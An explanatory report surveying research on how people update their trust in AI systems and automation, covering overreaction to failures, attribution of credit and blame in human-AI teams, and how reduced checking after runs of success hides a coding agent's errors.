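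Trust can fall more after a failure than it rose after a success and still change by close to the ideal amount. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people rated their trust in a construction robot from 0 to 100. Their average rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot delivered some material successfully, then fell to 57.0 after it failed. If those scores were expected chances of success in per cent, the rise of 11.2 points would imply an S of about 2.1, and the rule would then predict a fall of 18.7 points. The actual fall was 19.5. The match may be a coincidence, since a trust score is not a probability and the robot also displayed a happy face when it succeeded. On a second task, trust fell by 20.1 points after a failure, though a learner who treated both tasks as the same kind should have changed their trust less by then.

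### Separate weights for success and failure

Testing for a real bias against failure takes a model that allows for one. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built theirs around three regularities from earlier experiments:

- Trust at any moment depends heavily on trust the moment before.
- Failures usually affect trust more than successes do.
- Trust settles down as a person gains experience with the same machine.

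Their model describes a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the range from 0 to 1 with a shape that depends on two running totals, α and β. Each success adds an amount ws to α, and each failure adds an amount wf to β. The predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β)

If ws and wf both equal 1, and α and β start at S × p0 and S × (1 − p0), this is exactly the ideal rule. If wf is larger than ws, the person gives each failure more weight than each success.

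The consequences of unequal weights don't fade with experience. For a machine of constant reliability r, trust in the model eventually settles at:

r × ws / (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

With equal weights this equals r, so with enough experience, trust matches the machine's reliability. To illustrate their model, Guo and Yang plot one case with ws = 20 and wf = 50. If a person with those weights worked with a machine that is right 90% of the time, their trust would settle at 78%, and more trials wouldn't raise it to 90%.

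Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered with a joystick while four drones alerted them to possible threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and they rated their trust after every trial. For most participants, the best-fitting weight for failures (wf) was larger than the weight for successes (ws). This is better evidence of a bias than a sharp fall in trust alone, because the model already accounts for the imbalance an ideal learner would show. It still isn't conclusive, because participants were rating trust and not the chance of a correct alert, and someone might reasonably give a machine that is wrong 30% of the time a trust score well below 70%.

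The model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for an equation of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for another existing model, after Guo and Yang had adapted both to use the same information. Part of the model's advantage probably comes from its steps shrinking over time. An equation with fixed coefficients reacts to the hundredth failure as strongly as to the first, whereas most participants' ratings varied a lot early on and then levelled off. The model's predictions relied on each participant's first ten ratings and then one more every ten trials. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

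An average also hides people who don't learn this way. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose ratings followed the model, "oscillators", whose ratings swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four people reported very low trust almost throughout. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three groups among 130 people working with a less reliable detector, which was right 62% to 70% of the time. The name "Bayesian decision makers" is slightly misleading, since a person can belong to that group and still weight failures far too heavily.

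In a memory experiment with 75 people, Yang and colleagues also found that people reacted more to failures than to successes. Failures were a good deal more frequent in this experiment than in the older studies.

### Reports that do not move

In all of these studies people rated trust. Biswas and colleagues asked for the chance, from 0 to 100, that the AI would be right next time, which can be compared directly with the ideal. Each of their 240 participants completed ten trials of each of the three tasks, for 7,200 trials in all. On every trial they chose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and reported their expectation again.

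The slope measures how far people's reports moved compared with the ideal. A slope of 1 means they moved as far as the updating rule prescribes, and a slope of 0 means the outcomes made no difference. The original analysis estimated a slope of about 0.5, so on average people's reports moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people overreact to failure, but differences between the studies might explain it. Lee and Moray's pump failed twice in 60 trials, so each fault was startling, while the grammar checker in this experiment was wrong seven times out of ten. The standard of comparison also differs. Where possible, Biswas and colleagues calculated S from each participant's answers about an imagined success and failure. The slope therefore partly reflects that people reacted less strongly than they had said they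 would.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their 7,200 trials and found that the reported expectation did not move in 67.3% of them and moved by less than five points in 76.4%. The overall slope was 0.494 (95% CI 0.405 to 0.586), but among only those reports that moved, it was 0.949 (95% CI 0.831 to 1.081). The overall slope therefore largely reflects a mixture of reports that did not change and reports that made roughly a full update, rather than people making half an update every time. Biswas and colleagues call this distinction between whether a report moves and how far it moves the "belief update gate".

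The figure of 0.949 comes from trials selected for having shown a change, so Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding from it that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all. They also warn that a participant's belief may have changed even when her report did not. She may have learned nothing, but she may also have changed her mind by too little to be worth reporting, rounded to a convenient number, or grown tired of the slider.

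Rounding could explain much of this. The eleventh success in the engineer's example raises an ideal learner's expectation from 0.850 to 0.857. That is less than one point on a slider from 0 to 100, so someone who thinks in steps of five would leave the slider where it was. After several such outcomes, they might move it five points at once, and that one change would reflect what they had learned from all of them. They would give many unchanged reports and a few large changes even if they were learning perfectly well, and the slope among the reports that moved would overstate how much they learned from each outcome.

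The pattern of changes in people's reports partly fits this explanation. People were more likely to change their report when the outcome was further from what they had expected. They changed it on 36% or 37% of the first three trials of a task and on about 29% to 33% of later trials, when an ideal learner would also have made smaller changes. For surprises of the same size, people were slightly less likely to change their report after the AI succeeded than after it failed.

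Rounding doesn't explain why some participants never changed their reports in 30 trials. The outcomes they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's, and their reports began each task about as far from the AI's actual accuracy, off by 29.5 points on average compared with 30.5 for the rest. By the end of the task, the others had cut their error to 21.1 points, while theirs was still 29.5. Even the others improved less than a learner with S = 10, who would have halved her error in ten trials, to about 15 points.

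Biswas and colleagues also tried to identify the rule behind each person's ten reports on a task. Among 13 models that could generate a whole sequence of reports, one in which the expectation never changes fitted best in 35.5% of 656 sequences, and one with separate learning rates for good and bad news fitted best in 26.1%. The ideal rule fitted best in six sequences, fewer than 1%. Ten reports are too few to say much about any individual, and the classifications are unreliable. In simulations, the method correctly identified only 60% of people who never updated and 40% of those who learned at different rates from good and bad news. Questionnaires on AI literacy and on the tendency to trust automation did not predict whose expectations would stay the same.

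In the original analysis, participants who reported expecting more of the AI were more likely to let it answer for them, even after accounting for their confidence in themselves. If the participants whose reported expectations never changed were answering honestly, some of them probably kept delegating grammar questions to an AI that had just got them wrong seven times out of ten.

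## Does the team's result change trust in the AI, whatever the AI contributed?

People who work with an AI often find out whether the task succeeded but not whether the AI did its part correctly. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its human partner corrects 75% of its errors and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. In 100 tasks, the AI makes 20 errors, the partner corrects 15 of them, and the team succeeds 95 times. Fifteen of those 95 successes, or 16%, contain an AI error. Anyone who credits the AI with every success will think it is right 95% of the time, overrating it by 15 percentage points.

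The size of the gap depends on how good the partner is. If r is the AI's reliability and c is the share of its errors that the partner catches:

team success rate = r + (1 − r) × c

| AI's reliability | Team success if the partner catches no errors | If the partner catches 75% | If the partner catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

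When a human partner catches more of the AI's errors, the team's results improve but become a worse guide to the AI's reliability. The results match the AI's reliability exactly if the partner catches no errors. But if the partner catches 95% of them, the team does almost as well with an AI that is wrong 40% of the time as with one that is wrong 10% of the time.

Team successes are therefore much weaker evidence about the AI than team failures. Suppose the partner who catches 75% of errors thinks the AI is equally likely to be right 80% or 60% of the time. If she checks one of its answers and finds it right, the chance that it is right 80% of the time rises from 50% to 57%. If she learns only that the team succeeded, the chance rises to 51%, and it takes about five team successes to match one right answer she has checked. A team failure lowers the chance to 33%, the same as an AI error she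 sees for herself, because this team fails only when the AI has made an error.

An engineer who corrects her coding agent's mistakes herself is unlikely to credit it with the team's record, but her manager may see only that 95 releases in 100 work. If he ends her reviews because he thinks they waste time, 20 releases in 100 will fail. The engineer can also overestimate the agent if automated tests or a colleague catch errors that she never hears about.

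*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) reports an experiment with a gap of this kind. Students consulted ChatGPT on problems in reasoning, data interpretation and judging the credibility of information. In the group that used it freely, ChatGPT's recommendations were right 66.3% of the time, but the students got 72.4% of their final answers right. Another group also had to answer three questions about their reasoning before deciding. ChatGPT was right about as often for them (67.0%), but they got 75.1% of their final answers right. Judging ChatGPT by the students' final answers would therefore overstate its accuracy by about 6 points in the first group and about 8 in the second, where the students were more critical.

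### When people can see the AI's mistakes

In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, people could work out from the result of each trial whether the AI had been right, because there were only two possible answers. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, got a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. The screen then showed whether the final choice was correct, and participants rated their trust in the aid on a slider, which Yang and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

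The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The participant's first choice, the aid's advice and the final choice could each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Two of these almost never occurred, because they required a participant to agree with the aid and then choose the other picture. The table shows the average change in trust for the remaining six.

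| Participant's first choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Mean change in trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

Trust depended mainly on whether the aid was right. It rose by 1.6 points when the team failed because participants ignored good advice, and fell by 3.7 points when the team succeeded because they ignored bad advice. So when people can see what the AI contributed, they don't judge it by the result alone.

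The result still made some difference, which Yang and colleagues attribute to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a contribution by how things turned out rather than by its own quality. They illustrate this with two imaginary patients, Mark and Brian. A clinical decision system wrongly concludes that both are at very low risk of colon cancer. Mark insists on a colonoscopy anyway, which saves his life. Brian can't afford one and soon learns that he has cancer. The system made the same mistake about both men, but Brian will probably lose more trust in it.

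In the experiment, bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it misled a participant who had been right, compared with 3.7 points when the participant ignored it. The difference was statistically significant but fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Yang and colleagues also predicted that good advice would raise trust more when the final choice was right, but the difference between 1.9 and 1.6 points was not significant. They suggest that participants may have protected their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for correcting them.

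Yang and colleagues also tested for a contrast effect, in which people's judgement of one thing shifts because of something they compare it with. Interviewers, for example, rate a job candidate differently depending on the candidates they saw just before. Here the comparison was with the participant's own first choice. Good advice raised trust clearly more when it corrected a wrong first choice (1.9 points) than when the participant had already been right (1.2 points). A contrast effect would also make bad advice lower trust more when the participant had started out right. Trust fell by an average of 5.0 points in that case and 4.2 points when the participant had started out wrong, but the evidence for a difference was marginal (p = 0.07).

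These patterns may be less irrational than they look. Participants chose whether to follow the aid, and they presumably followed it more when they trusted it more. Under the updating rule, a failure lowers a high expectation more than a low one, so trust should fall further after errors that people acted on. But this would explain the whole difference only if trust had been about a third higher on those trials. That seems too large a difference within the same participant, so some outcome bias probably remains.

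The contrast effect is easier to defend. The pictures that participants got wrong were probably harder on average, and getting a hard picture right is better evidence of ability than getting an easy one right. Besides, trust is an expectation of help, and an aid that agrees with someone who is already right hasn't helped much.

Trust fell more after wrong recommendations than it rose after right ones, but no more than it should have. On trials where the participant was wrong both before and after the advice, a wrong recommendation changed trust 2.6 times as much as a right one. Where the participant was right both times, the ratio was 3.1. An ideal learner's ratio is 2.3 when she expects the aid to be right 70% of the time, 4 at 80%, and 9 at 90%. The comparison is rough, partly because the averages combine all three groups of participants, but it gives no sign that they overreacted to errors.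 By the last trial, their average trust was 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 for the aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, which is the correct order and, if anything, a little too low.

Outcome bias could matter most for people who check carefully. A careful person might start with the right answer on 20 tasks where the AI is wrong, and reject its advice on 15 of them. By the averages above, the AI's 20 errors would lower her trust by about 80 points in total, before counting any rises in between. Someone whom the AI misled on all 20 tasks would lose 100 points. The careful person would lose less trust over the same errors because she stopped most of them from doing harm.

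### Credit and blame

In joint work, each partner's contribution is rarely as clear as it is in a choice between two pictures. A team that succeeds 95% of the time could be an AI that is right 80% of the time and a partner who catches 75% of its errors. It could also be an AI that is right 95% of the time and a partner who catches none, or an AI that is right half the time and a partner who catches 90%. Someone who sees only the team's results has to guess how to divide the credit, and that guess determines how reliable they think the AI is.

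In psychology, an attribution is a judgement about who or what caused a result. Attributions are self-serving when people credit their successes to their own ability or effort and blame their failures on other people or circumstances. If people did this with an AI teammate, they would underrate it, because they would take credit for its good work and blame it for failures that were partly their own.

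Ren found a mild form of this. After learning whether each final answer was right, students rated from 1 to 7 how much the result owed to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren combined the ratings into an index of self-serving attribution:

index = ½ × [(internal − external after right answers) + (external − internal after wrong answers)]

"Internal" is the average rating for ability and effort, and "external" is the average for the AI's advice and the task's difficulty. The index averaged 0.42 among students who used ChatGPT freely and 0.21 among those who also answered the reflection questions. Both figures are small for an index that can run from −6 to 6. A positive score isn't necessarily a bias, because a student who gave up a right answer for ChatGPT's wrong one has good reason to blame ChatGPT.

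A cleaner test makes the result independent of what anyone did. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app that they introduced as an intelligent teammate, then told each student, at random, that they had come either first or 68th out of 74 players. Winners and losers did not differ significantly in how much they attributed the outcome to the app or to themselves. With so few students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It also measured attribution to the app with only one statement, "the app deliberately acted in the given way", which isn't quite a measure of credit or blame.

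In experiments with robots, people have been both generous and self-serving. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one in which people worked with a robot named Nao. They held themselves more responsible than Nao for success, as self-serving attribution predicts. They also held themselves more responsible for failure when Nao was their subordinate or peer, and held Nao more responsible only when it was their supervisor.

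In another experiment, groups of two people and a robot worked on two versions of a survival problem, and the researchers arranged for each group to succeed at one and fail at the other. Participants gave the robot more credit and less blame than they gave themselves, but they blamed the robot more than they blamed the other person.

People may also accept more blame when their partner is an AI than when it is another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake processing loan applications, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system, and the story didn't show which member was at fault. When participants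 divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an employee 7 to 14 points more if the other member was an AI.

This happened both when participants imagined being the employee and when they judged someone else. But they still made self-serving attributions. In the study that compared the two viewpoints, participants gave an employee who worked with an AI 64.1 points when the employee was someone else and 55.6 when they imagined being the employee.

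Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see an AI as having less autonomy, or freedom to act differently. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which responsibility shifted to the human. But participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

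All four loan studies were about mistakes. An experiment that included a good outcome gives a different impression of how people treat AI. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to read about a driver at a junction in bad visibility, with a car that has priority approaching. The driver had an AI assistant that gives spoken instructions or vibrates the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants then rated, from −100 to 100, how responsible the driver and the assistant were.

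When the assistant was active, participants rated it 86 points more responsible for avoiding a crash than for having one. Their ratings of the driver barely depended on the outcome. After a crash, they held the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant, but after a safe outcome they held the two about equally responsible. In a follow-up with 194 people, an ordinary warning device without AI did not significantly reduce how responsible participants held the driver for a crash. Participants in both studies described the technology as a tool, but they assigned it some of the responsibility only when it used AI.

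Longin and colleagues describe the tendency to give the AI more credit than blame as an outcome bias, but part of it may be sensible, because a warning helps to prevent a crash if the driver acts on it but doesn't cause one if the driver fails to. The follow-up included only crashes, so it can't show whether people would give an ordinary warning device as much credit.

### Why the findings differ

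Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner. In their first study, participants who imagined working with an AI accepted 47.8 of the 100 points, while those who imagined working with a colleague accepted 40.8. Because 47.8 is still slightly less than half, the result doesn't mean that people always blame themselves more than the AI. Longin and colleagues instead compared good and bad outcomes, and the experiment with two people and a robot compared the robot with each of the humans.

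The partner's role probably matters too. People tend to blame a failure on whoever seemed to be in control, which would explain why they blamed a robot supervisor more than themselves but not a robot subordinate. It also fits the bank employee, whom participants saw as having more freedom than the AI, and the driver, who was at the wheel. People may give credit more readily than blame. Longin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people apply a stricter standard of moral agency when someone has been harmed, and evidence that people see advisers as having more control over good outcomes than bad ones.

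Viewpoint and culture may also change the answer. *Finding fault* studied outside observers, who assign responsibility in teams partly by imagining what would have happened if a member had acted differently, and notes that people judging their own team may be more self-serving. All participants in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* were Japanese, and the paper warns that people in Japan tend to attribute failures to themselves, so people elsewhere might blame a robot more.

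Responsibility is also different from trust. A driver can accept the blame for a crash and still decide never to rely on the assistant again. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) measured trust directly, after a human expert working with an AI had performed well or badly. The expert's errors lowered all three measures of trust in the expert, but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the team. This suggests that people don't automatically trust an AI less because its human partner failed. However, the researchers did not test whether the errors lowered trust in the expert more than trust in the AI, so the result doesn't prove that people treat the two differently.

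If people do credit the AI with successes and blame the human for failures, joint outcomes will mislead them even more than the opening example suggests. The partner in that example might credit the AI with all 95 successes and blame herself for the 5 failures because she didn't catch the errors. She would then believe the AI is always right, overrating it by 20 points instead of 15.

### Overrating a teammate to protect oneself

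People can think well of themselves without thinking less of a partner. In *What to Blame?* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2024), participants updated their beliefs in a biased way when feedback combined their own ability with a teammate's. The bias disappeared in a follow-up experiment that replaced the teammate with a random factor. In a further experiment, people distorted their beliefs more when outcomes came from human actions.

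King's College London's press release *How we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024) describes a study in which 426 students took a quiz, received feedback on their team's performance, and assessed both themselves and their partner. Students with a human partner gave more weight to good news than to bad when judging themselves or their partner. As a result, they were more confident in themselves but also more hesitant to swap their partner for another who might have been better.

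This differs from the usual account of self-serving attribution, in which a team member blames the partner for a bad result. She can also keep a high opinion of herself by discounting the bad result altogether, which protects the partner's reputation too. If she treated an AI teammate this way, her trust would rise after joint successes and hardly fall after joint failures, whatever the AI had contributed.

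The experiments don't establish whether people would treat an AI this way. According to King's College London, students without a human partner worked with a "virtual robot" and weighed good and bad news about equally. Zahra Murad, one of the economists, concludes that overconfidence "seems to be less of a problem" when employees work with a robot or an AI tool. But in their abstract, Coutts and colleagues describe the teammate's replacement as random. Unlike an AI teammate, a random factor doesn't work through a problem, make recognisable mistakes or explain its answers.

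The result shows that people can learn from mixed feedback without this bias when no other person is involved. Whether that carries over to AI depends on why the bias went away. If the bias arises only when another human affects the result, people should judge AI teammates more accurately than human ones. But a conversational AI could produce just as much bias as a human if any partner that seems to have abilities of its own triggers it. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to run the same experiment with an AI that really takes the quiz.

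### Delayed results from two AI advisers

When someone works with several AI systems and learns the result only after many decisions, they can't tell from a failure alone which system to trust less. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems through rewards, call this the credit assignment problem. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people handle this problem in a naval battle game.

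Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Once a minute, an adviser called DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft should protect the player's own carrier, and another called OffenseAI recommended how many to send against the enemy's. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. The final score appeared at the end of each game and depended on the damage to both carriers. The analysis covers 26 players, who each played six games.

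Both advisers sometimes gave poor advice, but DefenseAI's had more effect on the score. Players tended to score best when they launched their defenders late and gradually, whereas DefenseAI usually recommended launching several as soon as the enemy arrived. OffenseAI favoured attacking early, but the timing of the attack affected the score less. After a bad game, players had most to gain from changing how they defended, but many kept the same defensive strategy and switched from attacking early to attacking late. After good games, players who had attacked early were more likely to do so again.

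Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, in which players corrected for OffenseAI's advice when DefenseAI's was the bigger problem. They plausibly suggest that a player who has just lost may conclude that the defence was too weak and hold back aircraft that would otherwise have attacked. They also cite Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), who found that people tend to share responsibility for good outcomes but blame a single party for bad ones.

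The study had only 26 players, and its design leaves room for other explanations. Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from the scores in these games rather than by proof. They also judged players' choices partly against advice the AIs had given in runs without a human, but a player who departed from that advice would face a different situation and receive different recommendations. Difficulty changed from game to game, and an easier game always followed a hard one. Since hard games tended to produce bad scores, some players may have changed strategy because of what they saw in the new game rather than because of the last result. Players also saw a running score during play, so the feedback wasn't entirely delayed.

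Players may also have become more cautious without blaming either adviser. They shifted towards more defensive strategies overall after the heaviest losses, but not after milder ones. Parakh and Feigh asked players after every game how much they trusted each adviser, but haven't analysed the answers, which could show whether players lost trust in OffenseAI or just wanted to keep more aircraft at home.

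## Do people stop checking an AI after a run of successes?

How many of an AI's mistakes a person sees depends partly on how much of its work she checks. An engineer who reads every change her coding agent makes will find many of its bugs. If a run of good changes leads her to read fewer, she will find fewer bugs, even if the agent makes just as many. She may take this as a sign that the agent has improved, and read fewer still. By then, most of the errors that should lower her trust are in changes she hasn't read.

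Checking takes time, though, and someone with good reason to think an AI is reliable should check it less. If she checks less after a run of successes, she might be responding sensibly to the AI's record, or she might be starting a loop in which the record looks good only because she no longer catches the errors.

### How checking less makes an AI look better

Suppose the agent gets 10% of its changes wrong, and the engineer spots 75% of the errors in the changes she checks. In 100 changes, the agent makes 10 errors on average. If she checks everything, she finds 7.5 of them and misses 2.5. If she checks a fifth of the changes, picked at random, she looks at 20 changes containing 2 errors and finds 1.5. The other 8.5 errors get through.

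Her estimate depends on whether she divides the problems she found by all 100 changes or by the 20 she checked. If she divides 1.5 problems by 100, she might conclude that the agent is right 98.5% of the time. If she divides by 20, she gets an error rate of 7.5%, the same as she would have got from checking all 100. Checking less makes her estimate less precise, but it makes the estimate more optimistic only if she counts unchecked changes as successes. That is an easy mistake to make, because a month with one or two bugs feels like a good month and few people keep a tally of what they checked.

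Even a careful tally will mislead her if she checks less thoroughly as well as less often. The last row of the table shows the result if she starts skimming and spots only 30% of the errors in the work she checks.

| Share of changes checked | Share of errors spotted when checking | Errors found per 100 changes | Errors that get through | Error rate if she divides by all changes | Error rate if she divides by checked changes |
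|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 3.75 | 6.25 | 3.75% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 75% | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.6% | 3% |

The true error rate is 10% in every row.

A little luck is enough to start the loop. If she carefully checks the agent's first twenty changes, she has a 21% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though about two of the twenty are faulty on average.

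A habit that sounds reasonable can then make her check less and less. Suppose she checks 10% of the next 100 changes for every bug she found in the last 100. She begins by checking everything and finds 7.5 bugs, so she checks 75% of the next 100. She finds 5.6 bugs there, so she checks 56% of the 100 after that. Her checking keeps falling by a quarter each round. After ten rounds she checks less than 6% of the changes and finds a bug about once in 240 changes, while the agent is still wrong one time in ten. If its error rate then doubled to 20%, the same habit would make her check more again, but it would take seven rounds before she was checking nearly everything. In the first of those rounds, about 19 of the 20 errors would get through.

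### When checking less makes sense

A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average:

cost of a check < error rate × detection rate × loss

The loss here is the extra time a team loses when a faulty change gets through instead of being fixed straight away. Suppose a check takes the engineer 15 minutes and catches 75% of errors. If a faulty web form gets through, her team loses 4 hours later, and if a faulty payment change gets through, it loses 40.

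| | Web form | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from a check if the agent is wrong 10% of the time | 18 minutes | 180 minutes |
| If it is wrong 5% of the time | 9 minutes | 90 minutes |
| If it is wrong 1% of the time | 1.8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Error rate below which a 15-minute check stops paying | 8.3% | 0.83% |

A long enough run of successes can justify checking less, because it lowers the error rate an engineer should expect. The ideal learner from earlier began by expecting the agent to get 70% of changes right and gave that expectation the weight of ten observations. After 26 correct changes in a row, her expected error rate falls to 8.3%, and checking web forms is no longer worthwhile. For payments, she would need 350 correct changes in a row. An engineer who stops checking both after thirty correct changes of each kind is therefore justified for web forms but stops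 far too early for payments. In practice the learner would need somewhat longer runs, because her checks miss a quarter of errors and so can't confirm that a change was correct.

Neither calibrated trust nor following this rule perfectly rules out overreliance. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) gives the example of an AI whose answers are right 80% of the time, partly right 10% of the time and wrong 10% of the time. Accepting every answer unchecked can be the best policy, yet it scores 0.15 on a measure of overreliance that counts a wrong answer as 1 and a partly right one as 0.5.

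The rule is incomplete because it counts only the errors a check catches today. Checking also lets the engineer find out whether the agent is still as good as she thinks. Suppose its error rate on web forms has dropped to 5%, so each check wastes 6 minutes on average. Checking one change in ten would then waste about an hour per 100 changes. If an update pushed the error rate up to 20%, each check would save her 21 minutes, and if she had stopped checking, she would lose 35 hours per 100 changes without knowing it.

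She can also do better than checking at random. If she can recognise the riskiest fifth of the changes, and it contains 8 of the 10 errors, she will find 6 errors by checking that fifth, compared with 1.5 by checking a random fifth. This may be the best argument for relaxed checking, since an experienced person might know where to look.

Without help, people don't seem to be very good at choosing which of an AI's answers to check. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw an AI's answers without any sign of its uncertainty did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. With one version of the interface that did show uncertainty, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, a modest improvement.

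In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and used a browser extension to record which other sites they visited. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as prior trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some people never checked, while others checked everything because they assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot. Yazan and colleagues class checking everything for this reason as underreliance, which seems a little harsh when the chatbot was wrong half the time. The people who never checked had little financial reason to, since they earned only ten pence per question.

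### Complacency and automation bias in older automation

Most of the classic research on this problem is about automation much simpler than a coding agent, such as cockpit systems that monitor an aircraft's engines. Researchers call it complacency when people check such a system too little because it has seemed dependable. Automation bias is a related tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other information, even when the other information is correct. It leads to two types of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation didn't flag it, as when an engineer overlooks a bug because the automated tests passed. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation.

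In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first empirical evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching failures. Their participants oversaw automation whose reliability either stayed constant or varied over time. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing when it failed. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant.

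The exception for people with nothing else to do suggests that the others could have caught the failures but had turned their attention to other tasks. The cost-benefit rule predicts something similar, because people give up more by watching a machine when they have other work to do. The participants may still have looked away too much, even if they were right to look away some of the time. The experiment also doesn't quite test what happens after a run of successes, because automation with constant reliability still fails at a steady rate. The result shows that steady reliability can make people less watchful.

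The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also found that automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

First-failure studies, in which automation works properly for a long time and then fails once, come closer to testing the loop. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that identified potential conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end, considerably fewer of them detected the conflict than when they handled the situation manually. The loop would predict this result, but controllers who hand over a task also follow the traffic less closely, which could make them miss a conflict however long the device had been working. It is also hard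 to collect much data on first failures because each participant can only be surprised once.

Similar trade-offs appear across 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. As automation did more, routine performance improved (average τ of 0.51), but people understood the situation less well (−0.29) and performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over (−0.34). The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them. A coding agent goes further because it also carries out the action.

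These 18 experiments support the loop only indirectly. They varied how much the automation did, not how long it had worked well, and they measured how well people took over from it, which takes different skills from spotting an error in finished work. The older results could understate or overstate the problem with AI. An operator can often check a machine by glancing at a gauge, whereas the engineer needs 15 minutes to read a change, so she is under more pressure to skip the check. But she doesn't have to catch the error within seconds.

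### Hidden faults in a coding agent's work

Recent experiments with AI suggest that people often miss its errors even when they do check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault that the checks missed. Participants were told in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

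Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a result (39%), even though they kept checking. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required checks, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the fault. In 23 cases, for instance, they only reran an example they already had or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for.

One task was to total a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing the code with a cancelled charge did not reveal the fault. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed a silent fault but did not recognize what the result meant.

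People who check like this will overrate an agent even if they check as often as before. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and an engineer examines every change but finds only 39% of the errors, the agent will look about 96% reliable.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a silent fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people check less because they have decided it isn't worth the effort, since someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure that the work is right. Some participants did make that decision, though, and one explained that the tasks "felt low stakes".

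More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who often delegate work to agents had apparently not become better at catching the agents' errors.

Dissanayake and colleagues also have some evidence that success itself makes people relax. One of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed before the experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In a small comparison from the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

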